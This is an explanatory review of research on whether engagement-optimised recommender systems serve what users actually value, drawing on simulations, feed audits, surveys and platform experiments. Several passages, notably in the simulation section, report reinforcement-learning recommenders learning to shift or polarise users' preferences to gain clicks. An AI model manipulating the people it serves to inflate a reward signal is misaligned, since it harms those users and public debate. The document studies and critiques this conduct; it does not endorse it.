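Logs don't record utility, so researchers who want to compare it with engagement need another source. One way is to simulate the users. The researcher writes a program that stands in for a person, sets how much each item is worth to that person, and can then measure both engagement and utility after every recommendation. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for using simulated users. Stored data can't show how people would react to a recommender that has never run, and researchers can't directly observe real users' preferences to check their estimates.

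Most of these simulations repeat the same loop:

1. A simulated user starts with some preferences, usually a list of numbers that fixes the value of every possible item.
2. The recommender, which sees the user's past reactions but not the preferences, picks items to show.
3. The user reacts according to a choice rule, typically a random one that favours better-liked items.
4. The recommender records the reaction, and the user's preferences may shift because of what they saw.

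The last step is the main addition to the two-selves model, in which the user never changed. A *myopic* recommender shows whatever will get the most engagement now. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning over a whole session will give up some clicks now to get more later, and if the user's preferences can change, changing them is one way to get those later clicks.

### Recommenders that change their users

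Carroll and colleagues represent preferences as a direction on a circle. An item's value to a user is highest when it points the same way as the user's preferences, and negative when it points the opposite way. All users start near 130 degrees. The probability that a user picks an item is proportional to e^(β × value), where β depends on the user's position on the circle. At 80 degrees β is 1, so a user offered an item with value 1 and an item with value 0 picks the better one 73% of the time. At 270 degrees β is 4, and the user picks the better one 98% of the time. A recommender therefore gets more engagement from users near 270 degrees, because they reliably choose what they like. Preferences change by a rule adapted from economics, in which people drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, while still giving some weight to their present ones.

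In this model, engagement is how much the user values the items they choose, given their preferences at that moment. Carroll and colleagues also score the same choices by the user's initial preferences, and by the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations, a change they call a natural preference shift. They treat the sum of the three scores as a better stand-in for true value than any one score.

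| Recommender | Engagement | By starting preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Reinforcement learning raises engagement by 31% over the myopic recommender by pushing users into one region of the circle, where they choose items that, on balance, were worth nothing to them by their original tastes. The myopic recommender pushes users the same way, but less. The penalised version is also rewarded during training for the two other scores, so its high sum is unsurprising. Its loss of engagement is more informative. Engagement is 30% lower than with the unpenalised version and 8% lower than with the myopic one. Carroll and colleagues describe this as slight, but a company might disagree.

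A real company couldn't compute these scores, because it doesn't know its users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each to infer users' preferences and predict how those preferences would change under a new recommender. The network ranked the recommenders in the right order but overestimated the manipulative one's score. Measured against users' starting preferences, it estimated that score at 1.28, when the true figure was −0.08.

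The designer also decides which preferences count. The starting-preference score records no gain for someone who comes to love opera after a few good recommendations, and Carroll and colleagues agree that a recommender shouldn't try to keep people as they are. Their natural baseline allows preferences to change, but it assumes that a random feed fairly represents life without a recommender. They also say that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that not every real setting will be like this.

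In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define this behaviour by comparison with an imaginary world where recommendations don't affect what users think later. The actual recommender exploits what they call *user tampering* if the same learning process would make a different recommendation in that world in at least one situation.

Their simulation offers a user thirty political posts in turn, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. There are five kinds of user. The "strong left" user, for example, clicks 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others, while the centrist clicks 40% of centrist posts and 20% of the others. One rule changes them. Every post from the opposing side makes a partisan user likelier to click posts from their own side, up to a ceiling of 75%. (Kasirzadeh and Evans take the idea from research in which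 exposure to opposing views on social media hardened people's politics, and they simplify it a great deal.)

A recommender might use this because it can increase total clicks. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks from the strong-left user if nothing changed. If eight right-wing posts were enough to raise the user to the ceiling, those eight would get 0.8 clicks and the other 22, all left-wing, would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

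Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that provably converges on the best policy in a problem this small. The recommender learned much the same plan. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying what kind of user they were, the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing posts, and the second half showing them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't use the plan on centrists, because nothing it showed could polarise them. It also followed the plan with kinds of user that were absent from training.

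The tampering gained few extra clicks. A simpler policy, which showed random posts for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best, got a similar number, though it also polarised users a little as a side effect. Yet Q-learning arrived at the tampering policy every time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it, which suggests that a small advantage is enough for such a policy to emerge. The simulation has no utility score, so the harm lies in the polarisation itself, and readers have to decide how bad that is.

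One remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a fixed model of the user's tastes predicts, so that changing the user brings no extra reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a user who becomes interested in politics independently would then keep getting the old feed. Telling such a change apart from one the recommender caused is an unsolved problem.

Restraint also reduces clicks in a simpler simulation from *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018), where a user's opinion responds to a feed that adapts to it. Across 17 settings of how strongly the feed favoured what got clicks, with 100 runs at each, a larger gain in clicks went with a larger distortion of opinion. The trade-off between them depended only on the user's characteristics, so changing the setting couldn't improve it.

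Each of these simulations uses an algorithm and a world built to fit it, whereas *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024) offers a general benchmark for existing algorithms. The benchmark tests whether a recommender that gets more clicks knows its users better or has become better at exploiting their weaknesses. It establishes users' initial preferences, collects training data, trains each algorithm and lets it interact with the users, and then computes two measures, a Manipulation Score and a Preference Shift. On both synthetic and real-world datasets, an algorithm could achieve a high click rate by prompting users to choose more documents they hadn't initially favoured, rather than by understanding their initial preferences better. The training data markedly affected how manipulative an algorithm became, and more powerful models were more sensitive to it.

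A standard based on initial preferences, though, can't distinguish a reader who discovers a new interest from one who is talked into reading junk. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) objects to definitions that count any significant change of preference as manipulation. The benchmark's result is good evidence that click rates reflect both how well a recommender serves users' preferences and how much it changes them, but how much of the extra clicking was bad for users depends on how one values acquired tastes.

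### Effects on other users and on creators

A feed also affects users indirectly, through other users. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates a small society in which users play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Users tend to copy neighbours who earn more than they do, and a user linked to a defector can ask the recommender for a new contact. The paper measures engagement by the number of contacts replaced, and the good of society by the final share of cooperators.

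The model makes the two goals conflict, because users surrounded by cooperators have no reason to ask for anyone new. Carvalho used reinforcement learning to train recommenders for each goal in populations of 10, 30, 100 and 500, and compared them with simple rules such as "always suggest a cooperator". The engagement maximisers generally left few cooperators, except in the population of 30, where about half the users still cooperated under the best engagement maximiser.

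Carvalho then let users switch recommenders by copying better-off neighbours. In a population of 1,000, a recommender that suggested cooperators started with a tenth of the users and ended with 56%. Cooperation reached 47%, against 6% when its rival had the whole population. The test doesn't show how well an engaging recommender would have competed, because the rival, which was supposed to represent an engagement maximiser, suggested people at random. The mixed population replaced nearly six times as many contacts as the population that used only the rival.

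Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study creators with a mathematical model instead of a simulation. Creators compete for engagement and can raise it by improving quality or using tricks such as clickbait. In equilibrium, where no creator gains by changing strategy, higher-quality content uses more tricks, a correlation that also appears in Twitter data. Average quality can fall when tricks take more effort. Ranking by engagement can also leave users worse off than random recommendations, and it produces less engagement than ranking by quality would.

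A simple example helps explain the stranger results. Suppose a plain item is worth 1 to a user, each unit of quality adds 1 and each unit of tricks subtracts 1. Both attract clicks, tricks cost less to produce, and users skip any item worth less than 0. Creators who compete for clicks will add tricks until their items are worth 0. If recommendations were random, creators would gain nothing from tricks or quality, so they would make plain items, each worth 1 to users. A creator who wants to use 3 units of tricks must also supply 2 units of quality to keep users from leaving, so quality rises with tricks. If tricks become more expensive and the creator cuts them to 2 units, only 1 unit of quality is needed.

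A company that tests a new ranking for two weeks would miss all this, because creators need time to respond. A test on a small share of users would miss it too, since creators would still be writing for the ranking everyone else sees.

### Click models and language models as shoppers

Recent work uses simulated users for a more practical purpose, as a cheap replacement for A/B tests. In *RewardRank*, Bhatt, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2025) address the problem that ten products can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, while a log usually shows what happened under only one of them. Putting good items first may not be enough, because five nearly identical laptop bags in a row may put a shopper off. They train one model on logs to predict the utility of a whole list, and a second to arrange items to maximise that prediction.

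The RewardRank paper tests its method in two ways. The first uses data from the search engine Baidu and a click model, which calculates the chance of a click on each item by multiplying the chance that a user looks at its position by the chance that they click the item if they look. The score is the probability of at least one click. In the second, a language model receives a query and a list of Amazon products, with instructions to act like a shopper with biases about position, brand and colour, and decides whether to buy. The table compares RewardRank with the logged order and with PiRank, a conventional method trained to raise NDCG.

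| Ranking | Chance of a click | NDCG, clicks as key | Purchase rate | NDCG, purchases as key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged order | 0.475 | 0.211 | 0.497 | 0.496 |
| PiRank | 0.525 | 0.378 | 0.528 | 0.408 |
| RewardRank | 0.536 | 0.370 | 0.561 | 0.401 |

RewardRank has the highest chance of a click and the highest purchase rate, but PiRank beats it on both NDCG scores. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that optimising NDCG is a poor way to maximise "true user utility". However, they define utility as whether the user clicks or buys anything, or how many minutes of media the user consumes, all of which are measures of engagement. The table shows that scoring behaviour item by item ranks the methods differently from scoring it for the whole list, but not whether either score is related to users' considered standards.

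Suppose that users of the invented feed from the first section always look at the top item, look at the second 60% of the time and at the third 40%, and click at the earlier rates once they look. Putting the teaser first and the tutorial last gives a 41% chance of at least one click, while the reverse order gives 30%. RewardRank's measure would therefore favour putting the teaser first, even though the reverse order was best for users.

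The language-model shopper doesn't fix this, and may make it worse. Its instructions give it biases, which a ranker can exploit to raise the purchase rate. Bhatt and colleagues say that conventional ranking fails to capture the decoy effect, in which a worse product makes a similar one look attractive. Their test counts a purchase prompted by a decoy the same as a purchase of something the shopper needed. The test is also somewhat circular, because the same prompt produces the purchase decisions for both training and scoring. A separate, more independent trial used real Baidu clicks and scored each method on relevance labels that people had assigned and no method had used in training. RewardRank scored 8.42, against 8.23 for the best rival. The gain is modest, and it concerns only relevance to a search query.

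*AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) aims to make simulated shoppers more like people by training a small language model on records of human shopping sessions. The model first learns to predict which page follows from each action. Then, for each step a person took, it compares that choice with three alternatives and where they lead, and writes an explanation of why the person's choice was better. It learns from these explanations.

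On a dataset of real shopping sessions, the trained model reproduced a person's exact next action 51% of the time, compared with 24% for the best earlier simulator. It averaged 5.1 pages per session, while people averaged 5.3, and its purchase rate was within 2.5 percentage points of theirs. Session averages can therefore be close to those of real people even when about half the individual actions are wrong. Bougie and colleagues also reran 55 past A/B tests from a food recommendation platform with simulated customers. An enhanced version, with a better memory and an extra reasoning step, came closer to the real results than any rival simulator.

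The outcome in all 55 tests was the number of pages visited, so success means AlignUSER can help a company predict engagement, which is useful if the alternative is weeks of live testing. In another experiment, Bougie and colleagues ask the simulated users how satisfied they are, and five film recommenders rank in the same order by satisfaction as by the share of recommended films viewed. Better recommendations may raise both, or the language model may have a built-in assumption that people like what they watch. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it has no human answers for comparison. If the assumption is built in, this kind of simulated user will never reveal a gap between engagement and utility.

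### One market under two measures of value

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, came close to testing how much the designer's choice of utility matters. They imagine that each person has a software agent that collects offers from competing platforms and picks one. The platforms can exaggerate. If an item is really worth r on a scale from 0 to 1, a platform reports

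reported value = r + λ(1 − r)

where λ runs from 0 for honesty to 1 for claiming perfection. An item worth 0.6 with λ = 0.5 goes out as 0.8. The agent learns an item's true value only after the user consumes it, and then moves its correction for that platform a fifth of the way towards the exaggeration it has just found. In the example, it would take 0.04 off the platform's next report, and about 0.18 after ten such disappointments.

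In a synthetic market with 16 platforms that learned how much to exaggerate, users' average utility without the corrections was 0.039 lower than if they had stayed with their original platform. With the corrections it was 0.048 higher, although about a third of users were still worse off.

Zheng and colleagues then built a market from Amazon's catalogue of musical instruments, which required a value for each product to each user. They mainly used the similarity between the text of the product's listing and a request generated from the user's past favourites. As a check, they replaced this similarity with the rating a statistical model predicted the user would give. The table shows the average gain over the original platform, with 95% intervals in brackets.

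| Measure of value | Fixed exaggeration | Platforms learn to exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | −0.008 (−0.0166 to −0.0001) | −0.008 (−0.0160 to 0.0004) |
| Predicted rating | 0.013 (0.0068 to 0.0195) | 0.009 (0.0024 to 0.0148) |

Both rows use the same products, requests and offers, but the average user loses slightly by the first measure and gains by the second.

There is little evidence that either measure is the right one. In a sample of 130 real ratings, text similarity had a correlation of only 0.10 with what users thought of the products, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.27, so the true figure could be zero. In a second sample, of 119 ratings, the correlation was −0.19. The rating model predicted held-out ratings no better than a model based only on how generously each user rated and how well each product scored on average. Zheng and colleagues say that neither simulation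 establishes the welfare of real consumers.

One finding did hold when the measure changed, namely that correcting for the platforms' exaggeration works better than accepting their claims. The gain appeared in every version and was between 0.002 and 0.007 in the Amazon market. A simulation seems better at showing whether a mechanism helps than whether users end up better off overall, because the overall result depends on small differences in what each item is worth.

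### From simulated to real users

Simulation is useful for showing that a mechanism can work and for following it over time. Before the experiments, it was not obvious that a recommender with no concept of politics would learn to polarise people before serving them, or that it would do so even when a cruder policy performed about as well. Researchers can also remove one assumption and see whether the effect disappears, as it did for the centrists. But a simulation contains only the mechanisms its designer put in. If seeing opposing posts doesn't harden real people's views, the tampering policy gains nothing with them.

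A simulator could match every session in a company's logs and still be wrong about what those sessions were worth to users. In the two-selves model, two feeds had identical session lengths but very different utilities. Checking the simulated utility therefore requires evidence from real people beyond their clicks.

Such evidence is hard to get from outside a platform. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* observes that most popular recommenders are proprietary, and that calling a change in users harmful always involves a value judgement. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) tried to find out whether Amazon's book recommender had made it harder over the years for readers to change their preferences. It had access to only a biased fraction of the system's input data, which makes it difficult to attribute any trend to the recommender. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests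 that a company like Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and have the recommender take the answer into account, which requires neither a simulator nor a theory of manipulation.

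## Experiments comparing engagement ranking with what users say they want

Researchers outside the platforms can study real feeds by recruiting users. Each volunteer installs a browser extension that copies the posts the platform has picked, then answers questions about each post. Researchers can then compare the ranking with these stated preferences, which neither logs nor simulated users can provide.

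### The Twitter audit

The most direct comparison dates from February 2023, a few months before Twitter became X. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the first ten posts in each person's ranked timeline and hid the page while doing so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from the accounts that person followed, which is roughly what users see with ranking off.

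Participants then went through about twenty posts from the two lists, mixed together in random order. For each post they said how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to be shown posts like it (yes, no or indifferent). If a post was political, they also rated its slant, said whether it attacked political opponents, and reported how it affected their view of each side.

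The chronological list helps separate the algorithm's effect from the user's own choices. Someone who follows angry accounts will find angry posts in both lists, so extra anger in the ranked list comes from the ranking. The table shows the ranked list's average minus the chronological list's, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
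| Anger felt by the reader, all posts | +0.27 |
| Partisan slant | +0.24 |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants posts like this, political posts | −0.18 |

As a rough guide, on a bell curve a shift of 0.47 standard deviations moves the average to the 68th percentile of the comparison group, while a shift of 0.06 moves it only to the 52nd.

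Overall, ranking served users' stated preferences slightly better than showing the newest posts first, but it did worse for political posts. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend longer on the ranked timeline. Users' behaviour and survey answers therefore agree for posts in general but conflict for political posts. The audit doesn't support the broader claim that engagement ranking shows people what they don't want.

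Readers felt more of all four emotions with the ranked posts, including happiness (+0.12). Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier but less angry, because companies test for retention and people presumably come back to what makes them feel good. They also had GPT-4, a language model, label the posts for slant, hostility and the author's emotions. Its labels gave similar results, so the readers' own politics are unlikely to explain the differences in content.

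The audit measured how satisfied participants were with individual posts just after reading them. Participants couldn't scroll past a post as they normally would, and they were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Ranking the same posts by users' answers

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the same posts. They scored each post 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. This analysis was exploratory, unlike the main comparison, which they had preregistered.

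Compared with Twitter's ranking, the new timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile posts. It also contained more posts that people wanted, which its design made almost certain. Nearly all the fall in partisanship and hostility came from showing fewer posts by the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

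This isn't obviously a failure by the users' own standards, since they got what they asked for, but it harms public debate. A small change seems to avoid much of that harm. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and readers saw no extra material from their own side. The total score for stated preference stayed the same because only tied posts changed places.

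A platform could choose from thousands of posts instead of twenty, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. Readers might welcome civil posts from opponents if the pool included any.

### Ideal and actual preferences

Economists tend to distrust what people say they want when the answer has no consequences for them. People who say they don't want angry posts may be describing who they would like to be, and may no longer feel that way when they next open the app. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tested this by basing some recommendations on people's ideal preferences and others on their actual preferences.

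The researchers first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to train two models, one for each kind of preference. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles and were recommended one of the remaining ten, based on their actual preferences, their ideal preferences or chance. The ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. Participants had to read an article, but could choose between the recommended one and a random one. Afterwards, they all read and rated the recommended article whatever they had chosen, so the ratings don't come only from people who chose it.

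The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed. The ratings run from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Participants also said they would pay about 19% more for the service based on ideals. People still felt better off after reading the article, and the results did not differ between those who had chosen it and those who hadn't. These results suggest that people's ideals don't disappear once they read the article.

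A sceptic could object that the same ideal may have shaped both what people said they wanted and how they judged it afterwards. Someone who thinks they ought to read about pensions will probably also say that doing so did them good. Nobody checked a week later whether the advice had been useful, and the willingness to pay was hypothetical. In the experiment's one real choice, 60% of those offered the ideal article chose a random one instead.

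The ideal recommendations do better by users' considered standards. If enjoyment counts equally, the result is closer to a draw, because the loss of 0.50 in enjoyment is about the same size as the gain of 0.39 in time well spent.

### Quick choices and careful ones

If snap decisions distort what recommenders learn, the distortion should grow as people choose faster. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this using people's tendency to favour recommendations from others of their own race or gender, a bias most would disown.

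In the first of two laboratory experiments, 981 people picked four films from a list of 42, each recommended by a stranger. The researchers randomly attached names that signal race and gender to the recommendations, so the names carried no information about the films. To vary time pressure, they gave some participants five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, and others fifteen minutes and a clock counting in minutes.

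The evidence that haste makes people more biased when choosing films is weak. In the first experiment, unhurried participants chose films recommended by their own group 1.4 percentage points more often than other films, and hurried participants chose them 3.1 points more often. Judging by the significance levels, the difference between those two figures could be due to chance. In the second experiment, with 753 white men, the figures were 0.8 points without the rush and 0.5 with it, neither distinguishable from zero.

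The evidence about algorithms looks stronger. Agan and colleagues trained one model on hurried choices and another on unhurried choices, then used both to rank films for the same people, whose choices were not in either model's training data.

| Extra places given to own-group recommendations | Trained on hurried choices | Trained on unhurried choices |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 2.7 | about 1 |
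| Second experiment | 3.3 | 1.9 |

A recommender can show a bias that is hard to detect in the people it learned from, because its predictions average away much of the noise in individual choices and ranking turns small differences in probability into differences in position. If every film has close to an 18% chance of being chosen, one extra percentage point can move a film above many others. But a model can also turn a chance pattern in its training data into a consistent ranking. In the second experiment, the hurried choices were, if anything, slightly less biased than the unhurried ones, so the result only weakly supports the theory.

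Agan and colleagues also audited Facebook. They asked 662 American users to share their screens on a video call and rate the posts from people among the first 60 items in their News Feed, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely want to see). Interviewers noted the apparent race of each poster. News Feed tended to place posts higher when users wanted to see them, but among posts that a user wanted to see equally, those from the user's own racial group appeared 1.19 places higher on average. Among 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places.

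Agan and colleagues found no such difference in People You May Know, the tool that suggests new friends. This fits the theory, since users report giving more thought to adding a friend than to reacting to a post. But the two tools differ in many other ways, as the researchers acknowledge. For suggested friends, they asked how familiar the person was rather than whether the user wanted to add them.

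This audit also gives good reason to think that participants answered honestly instead of giving respectable answers. They didn't know that race was the subject, and none of the 50 whom the researchers asked guessed it. To hide a racial preference, they would have had to keep a running tally across 60 posts. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the Twitter audit, where a question about wanting hostile political posts has a fairly obvious respectable answer.

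Agan and colleagues suggest using such ratings to correct a feed. A company would survey a small sample of users, find which kinds of post get more clicks than their ratings justify, and lower the scores of those kinds of post in every user's feed. For companies without a survey, they suggest comparing a more automatic behaviour, such as letting a video play, with a more deliberate one, such as writing a comment, and treating the difference as a sign of bias.

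### Replies and values on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) gives a reason to be careful with that second suggestion. The researchers collected the X feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire on 19 basic values, including tradition, caring and security. The researchers then used a language model to label the values expressed in each post from accounts the participants followed, and worked out which values made a post more likely to reach the algorithmic For You feed.

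They compared orderings of the 19 values with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation between users' own values and the values in posts from accounts they followed was 0.30. The correlation between users' own values and the values the algorithm promoted was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, the latter correlation was slightly positive for Republicans.

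Replies may be part of the reason. The values in posts that people liked or reposted correlated with their own values at between 0.22 and 0.41. For posts that people replied to, the correlation was near zero, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. People often reply to argue, and X gives a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like. Users who argue with a post may therefore get more posts like it.

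Replying to a post takes more effort than liking it, but here replies are a weaker sign of what users value. The effort a behaviour takes is therefore a poor guide to whether it reflects considered preferences.

The evidence on replies is limited because they made up only 6.8% of recorded reactions. The analysis of personal engagement used 961 reactions from 149 people, which implies about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test of the feedback loop. A news article by Gault (2026), *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, goes further and describes an algorithm that learns what people hate and shows them more of it. The article also quotes Epstein as unsure why Democrats fare worse. They may argue more, or X may have more right-wing content.

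The study compared the content of posts with people's values, but didn't ask whether people were satisfied with the posts. Someone who ranks caring above security may still want to know about a burglary in their street. A second audit, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), also measured only content. It used software agents in place of volunteers and found a similar political asymmetry. For left-leaning users, the For You feed contained 80% more toxic content than the chronological feed, while for right-leaning users the two feeds didn't differ significantly.

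### Feeds that users set themselves

Another approach is to rank posts by preferences that people enter themselves. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes experiments with 141 and 250 participants, who set sliders for the same 19 values while software reordered posts to match. On the project's page, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that the average agreement between these feeds and engagement-ranked ones was 0.06 on Kendall's τ, which means the two rankings put about 53% of pairs of posts in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

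Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms fundamentally fail to reflect the values users desire. The figure shows that the two rankings have little in common, but users could find two unrelated rankings equally satisfying. Participants could recognise a feed built on their chosen values 72.6% of the time when one slider was active and 61.5% when several were, which shows that the controls work but not that anyone is better off with the resulting feed.

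Bonsai, a system from researchers at Princeton and the Swiss university EPFL, lets users of the social network Bluesky shape their feeds with plain language instead of sliders (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, *Bonsai*, 2025). Users describe the feed they want, choose where posts should come from, write instructions about what to include or leave out, and set priorities for the ranking. They can revise all of this later, and the revisions could be useful evidence on whether stated preferences last. A single survey would miss what someone learns by asking for long essays on Monday and removing them on Thursday. But a feed that follows its user's instructions matches stated preferences by design, so the match isn't evidence that the user benefits.

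MySky, also on Bluesky, has reached many more people. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports more than 60,000 users by the end of August 2026. MySky scores posts on how engaging they are likely to be and how constructive they seem, and users decide how much each score counts. Reasoning, curiosity and compassion raise the constructiveness score, while scapegoating and outrage lower it. The number of users shows that people are interested in such controls, but it measures engagement, not whether users find the feed useful or satisfying.

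*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), by Stray, Baker and colleagues, provides experimental evidence on the ideas behind MySky. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, on Facebook, X and Reddit at once, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Two alternatives promoted posts that software rated as likely to bridge divides, and one of those also demoted toxic posts. The others added news from credible outlets or replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties or to challenge stereotypes.

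Across the five, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Well-being didn't change measurably, and people reported slightly fewer positive experiences.

In this experiment, the researchers asked users about their satisfaction and well-being over months instead of minutes. The results show that moving a feed away from pure engagement doesn't automatically make its users happier. But the researchers chose these rankings for their social benefits, so we can't infer from the result how people would fare with a feed ranked by their own stated preferences. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so phone feeds stayed the same.

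### Paying people to leave

Economists can measure welfare with less reliance on opinions about posts by paying people to give up a platform, then recording the price they demand and how they feel without it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. People typically wanted around $100 to leave for those weeks, yet those who left reported somewhat higher well-being. They also spent more time with family and friends, knew less about the news, held less polarised views and used Facebook less after the experiment.

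Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, offer one explanation for such prices. They asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed. The students wanted $59 on average, but they would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. People seem to stay on these platforms largely because they don't want to be the only one absent.

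Both studies measure something closer to welfare than clicks, but they measure the effect of the platform as a whole. Suppose keeping up with friends is worth $50 a month to someone, and the ranked feed costs them $20 a month in regretted time. They would demand $30 a month to leave, even though the feed harms them. Students could also be stuck in a collective trap on an app with flawless ranking. An experiment to test the ranking objective would have to change only the order of the posts and keep the friends, messages and app the same.

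In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their own future screen time, which reduced use substantially. From this and other results, they estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This is some of the best evidence that the unwanted scrolling in the two-selves model is common in real life, but it doesn't separate the effect of ranking from the effects of notifications, habit or boredom.

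### What a copied feed leaves out

The audits compare two lists for the same person at the same moment, so differences between people can't explain the result. Researchers can also run them without the platform's permission. The audits can show that a ranking promotes posts its readers say they don't want, as the Twitter audit did for political posts.

Comparing the two lists misses posts that appear in neither, such as niche posts that a few people would have loved. A scale of yes, no and indifferent also can't show how much more a user valued one wanted post than another.

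The Twitter audit may also understate the effects of ranking, because the algorithm has already influenced the chronological list used for comparison. People follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and authors write what it rewards.

Randomised experiments have a similar problem. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) contrasts two of them. In a 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, changes to the feed had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months. In a later one on X, the algorithmic feed raised engagement and shifted some opinions. Neither experiment tested how authors would write if everyone's feed changed. Only a platform could test that, by ranking the feeds of whole communities by stated preference until authors adapted and then surveying the readers.

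## Platforms' own surveys and live tests

A platform can change the ranking for millions of randomly chosen users, keep the change in place for months and show a survey question under any video. Outside researchers can run such tests only with volunteers and on a much smaller scale. YouTube and Facebook have run them for years, and their published results are the largest body of evidence on how engagement compares with what users say about their feeds. But the companies decide what to publish, and some of the most informative results became public only through a leak.

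### YouTube from clicks to stars

In 2011 YouTube's recommender maximised clicks, and views surged. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer in charge of search and recommendations, told Business Insider in *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* that the team came to distrust the increase because users were often hopping quickly between videos instead of finishing long ones.

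In March 2012, YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) announced a shift from ranking by clicks towards ranking by time watched. It likened ranking by clicks to suggesting a television show because many people had flipped past it. A later post specified that YouTube wanted suggestions that increased viewing over the next video and the ones after it, so a short clip that everybody finished gained nothing from being short. YouTube's reasoning was that if viewers watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier", which treats minutes watched as revealed preference. More viewing also meant more revenue for the company's partners.

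Goodrow wrote on YouTube's blog in 2021 that views fell 20% as soon as YouTube added watch time to its ranking. The change would have failed an A/B test judged on views. Goodrow's example is a tennis fan who wants Wimbledon highlights but keeps clicking on videos of people talking about the match in their bedrooms. The old system counted each of those clicks as a success, whereas under the new one a few seconds of talk counted far less than twenty minutes of highlights.

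Fortune (2019) reported complaints from inside and outside YouTube that optimising for watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. Goodrow concedes that not all watch time is equal, and says he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have watched a language lesson on the same site.

YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the video gets four or five. Most views never get a rating, so engineers train a model on the survey answers to predict how other viewers would have rated what they watched. They keep some answers out of the training data to test the predictions. This test can show that the model predicts ratings well, but not that viewers benefit more from the videos they rate higher.

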